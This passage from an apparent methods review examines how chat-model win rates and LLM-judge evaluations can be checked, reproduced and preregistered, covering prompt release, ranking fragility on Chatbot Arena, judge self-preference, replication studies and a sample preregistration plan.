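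The objection is weaker for in-house win rates. A developer's private prompt set is also fixed, and it may well come from the same annotators or users as some of the training data. The main difference is that people judge most of these comparisons. Singh and colleagues did not repeat the test with human judges, so the gain for an in-house evaluation could be smaller or larger than 26 points.

### The case for secrecy

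The fine-tuning result is also a good reason to keep prompts private. If training on similar data can double a win rate, win rates on a published prompt set will soon reflect mainly which developers trained on it. Publishing the prompts also helps a developer's competitors more than the developer, because competitors can prepare for the next comparison.

Some prompts are unsuitable for release. Live chatbot traffic like xAI's includes private matters, but it represents the company's users better than prompts written for a test. Other prompts take a lot of work to replace. GDPval's tasks take a professional about seven hours to complete on average, and each went through an average of five human reviews.

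The weakness of the argument is that secrecy hides the prompts from everyone except the developer, which has the most to gain from a high score. Several compromises would let outsiders check part of the result while some or all of the prompts stay private, at least for a time.

### Releasing a sample

GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI released the prompts and reference files for 220 of them, five per occupation. Experts in each occupation compared unlabeled work from the models and a human professional. For each of the 220 tasks, OpenAI collected three answers from each model and had three experts grade each answer, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

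The published win rates come from the 220 released tasks, so readers can inspect every task behind them. They can also see how much the mix of tasks affects the ranking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025), Claude Opus 4.1 won 48% of the time on PowerPoint files but 14% on plain text, the one format where GPT-5 did better, at 22%. A set with enough plain-text tasks would therefore have put GPT-5 ahead overall.

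Patwardhan and colleagues also disclosed flaws that a company would probably have left out of a launch post. Experts may have recognised some models by their style, and Grok's answers occasionally mentioned Grok by name. Claude's answers came from its consumer app, while OpenAI's models had web search and a tool for running code. The headline figure of 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.1 counts ties as full wins, so a model exactly as good as the professionals would score above 50%.

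OpenAI also helped outsiders by disclosing how it chose the tasks, which gave critics something specific to dispute. It took the sectors that contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake because AI's effects are concentrated in a few fields. Their benchmark leaves out government and real estate and includes chip design and cybersecurity. A developer can publish this kind of selection rule without releasing any prompts.

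GPT-5's results show the difference between an announcement and a partial release. At its launch in August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 matched or beat experts in "roughly half the cases" on an internal benchmark covering more than 40 occupations. When GDPval came out the next month, the figure for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort was 40.6%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. The internal benchmark was probably an earlier version of GDPval, and Patwardhan and colleagues mention that an earlier version of the tasks gave different win rates. But outsiders can't tell whether the figure fell because the tasks changed, because the graders changed, or because OpenAI rounded generously in August.

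Readers can learn little about the unreleased tasks from a released sample if the developer picked it. Patwardhan and colleagues report similar averages for the sample and the full set (a difficulty of 3.32 against 3.20 out of 5, for example), which is reassuring, but readers can't check the averages for the full set. It would be better for an outsider to draw the sample at random. If 10% of a prompt set consists of some unusual kind of task, a random sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one such task.

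Outsiders could repeat the evaluation, but each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average, so evaluating one model would take about 2,000 hours of work. OpenAI offers an automatic grader as a substitute. It agrees with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71% of the time.

### Custodians, fingerprints and delayed release

A developer could instead let an independent organisation write or hold the prompts, run the comparisons and publish the results. Outsiders would know that the developer had not chosen the tasks to suit its model. If the organisation published every run, they would also know how many attempts the developer had made, which they couldn't learn from any of the other compromises. But they would have to trust the organisation, and it would matter who paid for its work.

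Custody does not fully protect the prompts, because a custodian who tests a model through the developer's API has to send the prompts to the developer, who can keep them. Singh and colleagues could count duplicate arena prompts because Cohere had received them through its API. The custodian therefore needs new prompts for each round, a contract that forbids the developer from storing the prompts, or a copy of the model to run on its own machines.

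Without relying on a custodian, a developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its prompt set today and the prompts next year, and anyone could then confirm that the two match. The fingerprint is a short string of characters that a hash function computes from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and in practice nobody can recover the file from the string or construct a second file that matches it.

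The fingerprint proves that the set existed on a certain date and has not changed since. This is most useful when the date is before the opponent's release, because the developer can't have picked prompts on which that opponent does badly. The fingerprint doesn't prove that the developer kept the prompts out of its training data. The developer could also publish fingerprints of ten sets and later reveal only the most favourable set, so readers need to know how many fingerprints it has published.

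Fingerprints also let an outsider check a random sample of prompts without a custodian. The developer adds random characters to each prompt, so that nobody can confirm a guess at its text, and fingerprints each one separately. The outsider then chooses which prompts the developer must reveal. The developer can't swap an awkward prompt for a better one, and the rest stay private.

Releasing the prompts later would allow the most thorough check. Once the compared models are out of date, the developer loses little by publishing all the prompts, and outsiders can examine the choice of tasks, recount the ties and have new judges compare the answers. They can search for overlap with training data only if that data is public. The check comes too late for anyone who chose a model based on the original win rate, but a developer that expects it has a reason to be careful. The developer should publish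 the models' answers along with the prompts, because the opposing model may no longer be available to rerun.

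## Do published rankings hold up when others check them?

Outsiders can check a published ranking in three ways, depending on what its producers have released:

- With the individual verdicts, they can recompute the ranking and see whether other reasonable calculations give the same order.
- With the prompts, the answers and the judge's instructions, they can collect new verdicts on the same answers.
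- With a full description of the method, they can repeat the whole study, including new answers and perhaps new prompts.

A ranking that passes one check can fail another. For example, the arithmetic may be right even though a different judge would reverse the order. None of these checks can recover results that a developer never released, such as the ratings of private model variants it discarded.

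### Recomputing from the same votes

Chatbot Arena's operators have released large sets of votes, so outsiders can refit the ratings and test how much they depend on particular votes. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for small groups of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first.

Trying every group isn't practical. There are about 1.65 billion ways to remove two votes from a set of 57,477, and each would need a new Bradley–Terry fit. Huang and colleagues use a shortcut:

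1. Fit the ratings to all the votes, and start with the leader and its closest rival.
2. Use calculus to estimate how much each vote contributes to the gap between them.
3. Remove the votes that help the leader most.
4. Refit the ratings without those votes and see whether the order has changed.

The shortcut works because it treats the contributions as if they simply added up:

gap after removal ≈ original gap − sum of the removed votes' contributions

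The most damaging votes are then those with the largest contributions, so finding them only requires sorting. For about 50,000 votes, the whole check takes under three minutes on a laptop. The refit in the last step is exact, so every reversal the method reports is real. But the method uses estimates to pick the votes and can pick the wrong ones, so it may miss some reversals.

In a Bradley–Terry fit, as in an Elo update, a vote pulls on a rating in proportion to how far the result is from the expected one, so surprising votes have the most influence. If a model has a 95% chance of winning a battle, a loss pulls its rating down 19 times as hard as a win pulls it up (0.95 units versus 0.05).

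The two votes that decided first place on Chatbot Arena were upsets of this kind. GPT-4-1106-preview, in second place, had lost one battle to the model ranked 43rd and another to the model ranked 45th. Removing those losses put it ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. GPT-4-1106-preview had taken part in more battles than any other model, so a shortage of votes can't explain the change.

The table shows how many removals were enough to change the leader in each set of votes, with professional basketball games for comparison.

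| Data | Judge | Removals | Share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Human | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA games | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena | Model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | Human | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Human | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Human | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | Model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Human | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

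Neither human nor model verdicts were consistently more fragile. On Chatbot Arena, changing the leader took fewer removals with human votes, but changing the top three took fewer with the model judge. On MT-Bench, the model judge's ranking was more fragile for first place, the top three and the top five.

Huang and colleagues attribute the stability of MT-Bench's rankings to its expert voters and carefully written questions. Wide gaps between the models' ratings could also explain it, since MT-Bench covers only six models and rankings are harder to reverse when the ratings are further apart.

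### What a worst-case removal means

Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader, but the method looks only for votes whose removal would hurt the leader. GPT-4-0125-preview may also have had some odd losses, and removing those would have widened its lead. The result shows that the lead was much smaller than ordinary sampling error. It is not evidence that the two votes were dishonest or that GPT-4-1106-preview was the better model.

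The percentages in the table are hard to interpret because they depend on the number of verdicts. Suppose two models are compared directly n times with no ties. A lead is just significant at the 5% level when the leader has about 2√n more wins than losses, and removing slightly more than that many of its wins reverses the order. That is about 9% of the verdicts when n is 500, 2% when n is 10,000 and 0.2% when n is a million. A large arena can therefore have a statistically significant leader that would lose its lead if a very small share of the verdicts were removed.

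Resampling is a less demanding test. The analyst draws prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the ranking, repeating the process thousands of times. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) applied this test to a ranking from the same study, which ordered eight models by how consistently each extracted the same structure from a prompt. The last-placed model stayed last in 99% of the resampled rankings, but the first-placed model stayed first in only 68%, and the middle four each kept their place in 27% to 48%.

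Sarkar also found that some prompts had been measured more than once and that the repeated measurements could be combined in two equally defensible ways. Switching between them changed the results of four of the eight models. Sarkar re-examined seven claims and assumptions without new data, and only one remained strongly supported. The study did not involve win rates, but many win-rate tables also average scores over a few dozen prompts per model and sort the results.

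Authors can check their own work this way only if they keep the raw outputs. The second version of *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a paper on having a model review its own work in a fresh session, corrects a claim that one ranking held in all three runs. The leading method had come first in only one. Its authors also dropped a run for another method because they couldn't confirm that the stored text was unedited model output.

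### New verdicts on old findings

Researchers can use new verdicts to test both an earlier result and the explanation for it. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) did this for the tendency of model judges to prefer their own outputs.

Earlier studies excluded cases where the judge's own answer was better. But a judge that couldn't solve a maths problem may also fail to recognise the correct solution, and might be just as likely to choose another model's wrong answer as its own.

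Roytburg and colleagues therefore added a control. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with a wrong answer from a different model, kept the correct answer the same, and asked the judge to choose again. Self-preference is then

probability of choosing its own worse answer − probability of choosing another model's worse answer

averaged over the prompts. If a judge chooses its own wrong answers 50% of the time and other models' wrong answers 45% of the time, only 5 points count as self-preference.

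They applied the control to the methods of four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and both Chen-led groups. Across 37,448 pairs of answers, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded the control, and 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. The table gives some individual results.

| Judge | Task | Judge's worse answers | Chose its own worse answer | Excess over control |
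|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 59 | 49.2% | −17.8 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths | 144 | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Maths | 29 | 49.7% | 9.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | Maths | 20 | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 324 | 43.5% | 22.9 points |

Self-preference remains under this test but is much smaller. About 51% of the findings passed the significance test, compared with the roughly 5% expected if no judge favoured itself. The control also changed which judges looked worst. On coding problems, Qwen 2.5 72B went from one of the lowest rates of self-preference to the highest. On news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to choose other models' worse summaries than their own.

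Some of the findings that lost significance could still be true. Qwen 2.5 7B's excess of 9.4 points on maths just missed the threshold (p = 0.051), and it was based on only 29 wrong answers. With so few answers, the test could miss a sizeable bias in a judge.

The control also has a weakness, because it ensures that both answers are worse than the same reference answer but not that they are equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues tried stricter matching, for example by using only control answers that contained the same mistake as the judge's, and got similar but noisier results. For open-ended tasks such as AlpacaEval, they also had to rely on other language models to decide which answer was worse.

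For some tasks, including AlpacaEval, they could reuse the original study's answers and reference judgments because Chen, Wang and colleagues had released them. Without that release, any difference in the results might have come from new answers instead of the new control.

### Repeating whole studies

The largest attempt to repeat human evaluations of language systems is ReproHum, a project involving more than 20 research groups. *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's search for studies to repeat among papers from 2018 to 2022.

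| Stage | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 177 |
| Included a suitable evaluation, at a cost of under about $2,000 | 116 |
| Author replied | 45 |
| Author could supply enough information | 20 |
| All the details were clear for at least one experiment | 15 |

Other researchers could have repeated the studies in fewer than 5% of the 116 papers using only public information. The number of participants was unclear in 59 papers, and the type of participant in 37. When authors replied but couldn't help, it was usually because they had left the position, often a graduate studentship, and nobody had kept the files.

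Belz and colleagues then chose six experiments to repeat. While examining the details, they found errors or design flaws in five, some serious enough to make the original conclusions unreliable. They gave up on exact repetition and decided to standardise each experiment, correct it where necessary, and have two laboratories run the new version.

*The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight of these repeats, covering six original experiments. The table shows how many pairs of systems kept their original order.

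| What the raters did | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|
| Chose the paraphrase closest in meaning | 6 of 6, and 6 of 6 in a second repeat |
| Chose the most and least informative of four summaries | 6 of 6 |
| Rated the readability of questions and answers from 1 to 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Chose the better of two summaries | 1 of 1, and 0 of 1 in a second repeat |
| Rated how well a rewritten sentence kept its meaning, from 0 to 100 | 6 of 15 |
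| Looked for factual errors in definitions | 1 of 3 |

Altogether, 29 of 41 pairs kept their order, when about half would have done so if the new results were unrelated to the old ones. The failures to replicate were large. In the test of rewritten sentences, the system that originally came first of six, averaging 90 out of 100, came last in the repeat with 46. In the test of definitions, the original raters found errors in 16%, 33% and 67% of the three systems' outputs, while the new raters found them in 57%, 51% and 54%.

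Pairwise comparisons, the basis of win rates, seem to repeat somewhat better than direct ratings. Over three years of repeats, scores from comparisons varied by an average of 16% of their mean, and scores from direct ratings by 23%. Experiments with more raters also tended to repeat better. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so the format may not explain the difference.

Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*, could not reproduce a comparison of how fluently several systems continued a text. Their participants chose ties less often than the original participants did. Without the original participants' individual responses, it is hard to tell whether most of them chose ties often or a few chose them constantly.

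The overall success rate is probably higher than it would be for the field as a whole, because the laboratories could repeat only experiments whose authors had kept good records and were willing to share them. The experiments also tested older systems, built for tasks such as summarising and paraphrasing, so the results may not carry over to chat models.

When an original study and its repeat disagreed, Belz and colleagues asked several language models to do the raters' task as a "sanity check". On the definitions, the models put all three systems in the original order. They take this as a sign that the original was closer to the truth, though they stress that the repeat may have been done properly but drawn unusual raters. This reasoning is risky for anyone evaluating model judges, because researchers usually decide whether to trust a judge by comparing it with human ratings, so they can't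 also use the judge to decide which human ratings to trust.

### What papers report

More recent papers still leave out much of what others would need to repeat the work. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used human raters to evaluate longer pieces of generated text. They checked each paper for 20 details, such as the number of raters, their instructions and their pay. They expected 15 or 16 of these to be relevant to most studies, but the median paper reported seven.

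About 85% of the papers gave the number of samples and 77% gave the number of raters. Only about half included the raters' instructions, and 9% reported any statistical measure such as a confidence interval. None used a power calculation, which estimates in advance how many samples a study needs to detect a given difference. Mei and colleagues gave credit for any mention of a detail, however vague, so actual reporting was probably worse.

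Half of these papers also used model judges. In a larger survey, *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract information from 14,171 conference papers and analysed the 3,334 that covered common text-generation tasks. Model judges appeared in less than 1% of papers before 2023 and in 46% in 2025, when they overtook human evaluation (43%). Only 16% of the 2025 papers reported checking a model judge against human ratings. These figures are approximate, since people who checked a sample of 90 papers agreed with the language model 89% of the time on whether a paper had compared a model judge with human ratings.

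Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) propose a remedy in *LLJ Cards*, a list of 45 questions for anyone using a model judge. Some cover the basics, such as the judge's version, the date of access, the settings, the prompt and how the final score was computed. Others ask which models, prompts and settings the researchers tried before choosing the final judge setup, whether they reported those results, and when they decided to stop. Honest answers to these latter questions would reveal much of the flexibility that readers can't see from a single published win rate. The list has the same weakness as the checklists that conferences already use, which reviewers rarely audit, as Mei and colleagues point out.

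### Judges that change or disappear

Even a complete description of a comparison may not be enough to repeat it if the judge model is no longer available. Sarkar used eight models through a commercial service, and four were withdrawn within ten weeks. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay marking, the provider withdrew one judge after it had marked the Portuguese essays but before it marked the English ones.

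A judge can also change while its name stays the same, because some names are aliases for whichever version the provider currently prefers. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) reports that in July 2026 "gemini-flash-latest" pointed to Gemini 3.5 Flash and "deepseek-chat" pointed to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Someone who ran the same code a year later could get different models without any error message.

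Recording the exact version would solve this, but providers don't always reveal it. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) could not establish the exact version of Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the access service didn't expose it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) notes that most providers also don't disclose whether they run a model at reduced numerical precision to save money.

The essay-marking study checked for hidden model changes by having every judge mark the same 12 essays at the start of data collection, partway through and at the end. If the marks shift by more than the judge's normal variation, the model has probably changed. Twelve essays are enough to detect a model's withdrawal or a large change, but not a small shift in the judge's preferences.

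Some variation remains even when the model stays the same, as Yorke's repeated runs at temperature zero showed. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reran the same prompts on three hosted judges, in most cases with a slightly different form of request. The new replies changed 7 of 1,152 scores for GPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. The service used for these runs sets the temperature itself and doesn't report it.

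Some newer models don't let users set the temperature. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5, and neither accepted a temperature setting.

### The smallest release for each check

Because hosted judges are so hard to hold fixed, the original verdicts are the part of a study most worth saving. They are also easy to release, since the verdicts from a single run of a comparison like Yorke's would fit in a small spreadsheet. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) came with the raw outputs of all 170,890 of its judge calls, along with the human labels, the exact prompts, and the version and call date of every hosted judge.

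| Check | Smallest release |
|---|---|
| Recompute the ranking | For each verdict: a prompt number, the two models, which answer came first, and the result. Also the scoring rule and any exclusions |
| Collect new verdicts | The prompts, both answers, the original verdicts, and the judge's full instructions, version and settings. For human judges, the instructions, the voting page and how they were recruited |
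| Repeat the whole study | The rule for choosing prompts, the compared models' versions and settings, and the complete judging and scoring procedure |

Recomputing a ranking doesn't require the text of the prompts or answers, so a developer can allow it while keeping its prompts secret. Outsiders can try other tie rules, correct the error bars and look for influential votes. If the data also includes the length of each answer, they can test length adjustments. Without the text, they can't tell whether the prompts were a fair choice or whether the verdicts were sensible.

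An outsider who collects new verdicts also needs to know how often the judge's verdicts change when the same comparisons are rerun, so the developer should run the judge at least twice and release both sets of verdicts.

Outsiders can repeat a study with new prompts without having the old ones, but they need a specific rule for choosing them. "Difficult questions from users" could describe many different prompt sets, so a different result might only mean that the new set was easier. If the compared models have been withdrawn, outsiders can only collect new verdicts on the stored answers. A developer that relied on a hosted judge could therefore also publish verdicts from a downloadable one, which outsiders can keep running after the hosted judge is no longer available.

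## What would preregistration prevent?

Preregistration is a public, dated commitment to a study's design and analysis before the results exist. It lets readers see which analyses the researchers had planned and which they chose after looking at the results, though researchers can still run extra analyses.

Preregistration is most firmly established in medicine. The Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's code of research ethics, requires researchers to register every clinical study in a public database before recruiting the first participant. According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), medical researchers set up the first registries in the 1960s to help find participants. The idea of stating hypotheses in advance came from a parapsychology journal in the 1970s.

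Psychologists now file plans on sites such as AsPredicted and the Open Science Framework, which time-stamp each plan and let the researcher keep it private until the study is finished. AsPredicted asks eight short questions about whether any data exist yet, the hypothesis, the outcome measure, the conditions, the analyses, the rules for excluding data, the sample size and anything else worth specifying in advance. Researchers may depart from the plan if they say what they changed and why.

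### Filing the plan after seeing the answer

The obvious deadline for registering a clinical trial is the first patient's treatment, because no results can exist before then. A comparison of two released chat models has no such deadline, so the developer can run the whole comparison and look at the win rate before filing a plan.

A developer can run the comparison before registering it, at very little cost and without leaving a public trace. Han and Kim paid about $157 for some 60,000 judge responses. At that average price, judging 500 prompts in both orders costs less than $3. The registered study would then probably give nearly the same result. When Yorke reran an unchanged judge on the same answers, the score moved by only about a point.

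A developer that secretly tries 32 defensible analyses and preregisters the most favourable one is as likely to win by luck as if it had not preregistered. The registration also makes any false result look more trustworthy.

A preregistered plan protects readers only if something that affects the result, such as the prompts, the human votes or the judge, is new after the filing date.

### Proposals for language and machine-learning research

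In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the main archive of language-processing papers and found only four that mentioned preregistration. They listed preregistration questions for different kinds of study, such as how the researchers will split the data and how many people will assess the output. For research on existing data, they suggested collecting a new test set or preregistering the human evaluation. Both suggestions suit win rates because researchers can't see votes before people cast them.

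They also recommended registered reports, in which reviewers accept or reject a study based on its plan and the journal publishes accepted studies whatever the results. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, tried this format in 2020 and 2021.

*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) splits preregistration into two parts, because machine-learning researchers can't know their final model in advance. Before training, they file the research question, the data, the measure of success and the models they will compare against. After choosing a model, but before testing it, they file its exact settings, any changes to the first part, and whether they have already seen the test data.

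Six PhD students tried the template in 90-minute sessions, using survey data to predict depression in teenagers. Several had to be reminded to commit to one option. When asked what they would do if the test result was disappointing, three described going back to the test data, and two of them thought they should be able to keep updating their plans. The sample is tiny, but the sessions suggest that filling in the template doesn't teach people why it matters.

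A developer could preregister a win rate in the same two stages. It would first file the claim and the rule for choosing prompts, then test judge setups and private model variants on a separate set of prompts. Before opening the prompts for the reported comparison, it would file the one variant and one judge setup it had chosen.

### Committing to a model that doesn't exist yet

Thomas and colleagues propose a way to make the judge new. The researcher:

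1. settles the whole procedure using current models
2. registers it, with a rule for which future models are eligible
3. waits for the first eligible model to be released
4. runs the registered analysis on that model

The researcher can try any number of setups in the first step, but can't test any of them on the model that will determine the result. The protocol works if a setup that produces a false finding with one model often fails to produce it with the next.

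To measure how often this happens, Thomas and colleagues used two labelling tasks in which they knew there was no real effect to find. In the first, models labelled 100 scientific peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The reviews predate widely available chat models, so the correct share of AI reviews is zero. In the second, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. Models should pick the second day about half the time, but a researcher promoting a diet programme would want them to pick it more often.

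The study tested 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each in 11 configurations that varied the instructions, examples, sampling settings and whether the items came singly or in batches of ten. It counted a configuration as "hacked" if the model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time. The study then checked whether the same configuration also met the threshold with the next model released.

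| Task | Hacked cases | Stopped by the next model | Share stopped | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 54% to 88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58% to 84% |

For example, GPT 5.1 labelled 8% of the reviews as AI when the instructions hinted that polished, generic wording was suspicious. The next model to give valid answers labelled only 2% as AI. Batching had a more persistent effect, pushing three successive models over the threshold.

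Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had produced a false finding with the previous model, but six of them did not do so with Grok 4.20.

Failure rates stayed fairly high against a more strategic researcher. At least 60% of hacks failed when the researcher registered the configuration with the most extreme result on the latest model, or the one that had worked on the most models so far. At least half failed when only one company's models were eligible, though some of those groups were very small. The protocol did not make real effects noticeably harder to detect, and the median wait was only about ten days for someone registering on a random date.

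Many of the hacks counted in the food-diary figure were probably luck. A model guessing at random would pick the second day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31% of the time. In the published results, 24% of all usable combinations of model and configuration crossed the threshold, and 27% did so immediately after a hack. A successful hack was therefore almost no help in predicting what the next model would do, and fresh data of any kind would have stopped most of them. The peer reviews are better evidence about deliberate manipulation. There, 12% of all combinations crossed the threshold, compared with 26% after a hack, so some configurations had an effect that lasted from one model to the next.

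Preregistration would still be needed with newer models. Four of the six models released after March 25 could be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher free to search again would usually have found a configuration that worked.

### What would carry over to win rates

Neither task produced a win rate. Both had only two labels and a known correct result, but often no correct result exists when a judge compares chat answers. Nobody has measured how often a judge setup that makes a model look better stops doing so when a newer judge is released.

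The protocol should help most against results that depend on the quirks of a single judge. If a developer finds that its model leads only when GPT-4.1 gives a verdict without an explanation, it can't count on the same lead with a judge that nobody has used yet.

Preregistration should help much less against leanings that judges share. In Han and Kim's data, judges from two different companies both gave Google's models higher win rates than voters did. A developer whose model benefits from a shared leaning will probably keep that benefit with a different judge.

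A new judge also doesn't correct for the choice of prompts. Suppose a developer looks at five categories and registers the one in which its model happened to give the better answers. Those answers will still be better when a new judge reads them. Only new prompts would bring the expected win rate back to 50%, so preregistering a win rate should require both new prompts and a new judge.

### What Han and Kim froze, and what they changed

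Han and Kim's comparison of five judges is an example of a registered win-rate study. Before requesting any of the verdicts they would report, they froze the judges' instructions, the code for reading the replies, the rule for combining the two answer orders, the sample of battles, four hypotheses and the analysis code. They had already set aside 1,000 battles for testing the pipeline, leaving 4,000 for the results.

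They then made two changes after seeing the results from the three Anthropic judges:

- They dropped a sixth judge, a model with downloadable weights, because they had not opened the hosting account it needed.
- They changed the majority vote among judges. The original rule required a valid verdict from every judge, while the new one let judges abstain.

The second change affected none of the hypotheses. The first could have, since anyone who has seen some results can guess whether another judge would help. But the main hypothesis would have failed either way. Han and Kim had predicted that the median rank correlation with human voters would be above 0.8, and it was 0.67. Even if the missing judge had matched the voters perfectly, the median across all six judges would have been only 0.78.

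Dropping one of the four low-cost judges could have affected the hypotheses about agreement between low-cost judges from different companies. It cut the number of cross-company pairs from six to three, and one of the remaining judges accounted for the whole benefit of requiring agreement. Han and Kim also disclosed that they never ran one of their planned baseline methods.

Without the registration, they could have called a correlation of 0.67 "broadly similar rankings", or left out the judge that agreed least with the voters. They did report the result without that judge, but labelled it as an unplanned analysis. (It was 0.78, still below the threshold.)

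*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, reports changes to its registered plan in a useful table that lists each registered analysis beside the one actually run. For one hypothesis, the team changed how it averaged the scores and treated empty answers, and the table shows that only five of the six models would have passed under the original plan. It also lists a registered check that the team didn't run.

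Some changes to a study's design follow from its original plan. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a study that dropped one group of tests after a pilot because a stopping rule written beforehand required it. The paper still reports this as a deviation so that readers don't mistake the final design for the original one.

### Running all the defensible analyses

Preregistration commits researchers to one analysis in advance, even when several others would have been just as reasonable. In a multiverse analysis, researchers run all the reasonable analyses and report the spread of results.

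*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) demonstrated the method on a published claim that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and women in relationships. The original p-value was 0.012. Steegen and colleagues listed other ways to define fertility and relationship status, estimate the next menstrual cycle and exclude uncertain answers, many taken from the original team's other papers. Only seven of 120 combinations gave a significant result.

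Running every possible analysis takes unusually little work for win rates. For the developer with 32 possible analyses, two judges assessing all 500 prompts in both orders would produce 2,000 verdicts, enough for all 32 analyses. The other choices only require recalculating the win rate from those verdicts.

The spread of results across analyses is harder to interpret. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman warn of an "illusion of probability". If 24 of 32 analyses favour model A, that doesn't make A 75% likely to be better, because the analyses share the same data and some are nearly duplicates. For example, the two tie rules always put the same model ahead in a direct contest, so including both counts each result twice.

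The analyses may also measure different quantities, as raw and length-adjusted win rates do. It makes more sense to report a separate spread for each, because a gap between the two isn't uncertainty about a single number.

Choosing which variations to include in a multiverse analysis is another researcher degree of freedom. A developer can add ten variations that favour its model and leave out those that don't. Rohrer and colleagues describe two teams that each ran a multiverse analysis on the same data about teenagers' wellbeing and use of digital technology. One team concluded that any link was small, while the other found a substantial link, at least for girls and social media. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* proposes asking a wider group of researchers to choose the variations.

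Yorke recommends a smaller version that avoids some of these problems. The evaluator picks a few plausible judge setups in advance and runs each one twice. The published result includes the list of setups, how far each one moved the score and how many individual outcomes it changed, along with the same figures for the unchanged reruns. In Yorke's own comparison, readers would have seen that which model led depended on whether the judge had to explain its verdict. Fixing the list in advance prevents the developer from dropping a setup that turns out badly.

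### A registration for one win-rate claim

The table is a model plan for a developer that wants to announce that its model A beats a rival, B.

| Field | Entry | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A wins more than 50% of comparisons with B on English requests from ordinary users. The claim succeeds if the whole 95% interval is above 50%. | Redefining success |
| Earlier results | Every previous comparison of A with B, and the number of private variants of A tested. | Presenting the fifteenth attempt as the first |
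| Models | Exact versions, instructions and settings for both, with the same length limit. | Tuning A and leaving B on its defaults |
| Prompts | The first 1,000 single-turn English requests made on a named public site after the filing date, without duplicates or personal details. | Choosing favourable prompts or categories |
| Answers | One from each model per prompt. Retry an error once, then count it as a loss. | Replacing weak answers |
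| Judge | The first general-purpose model released after the filing date by a company that built neither A nor B, if it passes a check against human votes. Instructions attached in full. | Searching for a favourable judge setup |
| Scoring | Both answer orders. Conflicting verdicts are ties, and a tie is half a win. No length adjustment in the main result. | Choosing the rule that helps A |
| Sample size | All 1,000 prompts, with no look at the results before the end. | Stopping while A is ahead |
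| Other analyses | Length-adjusted win rate, ties dropped, one alternative set of judge instructions, and a rerun of each setup. | Reporting alternatives only when they help |
| Publication | The win rate and all the verdicts within 60 days of the last verdict, whatever they show. | Shelving a bad result |

With 1,000 prompts, A needs a win rate of about 53.1% to succeed. If its true win rate is 55%, it has roughly an 89% chance of reaching that threshold.

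The judge field is the hardest to write. Thomas and colleagues advise making the rule precise enough for a stranger to decide whether a new release qualifies. They also advise saying in advance what happens if a model fails the checks or a new model family appears. The check against human votes could require the judge to pick the voters' favourite on at least 18 of 20 pairs of other models. The plan should also name a fallback, such as human judges, if no model passes within two months.

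Someone other than the developer has to record the date of the plan. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the exact second its plan was frozen and a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, but acknowledges that only a private repository records the time. Readers can use the fingerprint to confirm that they have the same file, but not that it existed before the results did. A registry such as AsPredicted provides an independent date for free.

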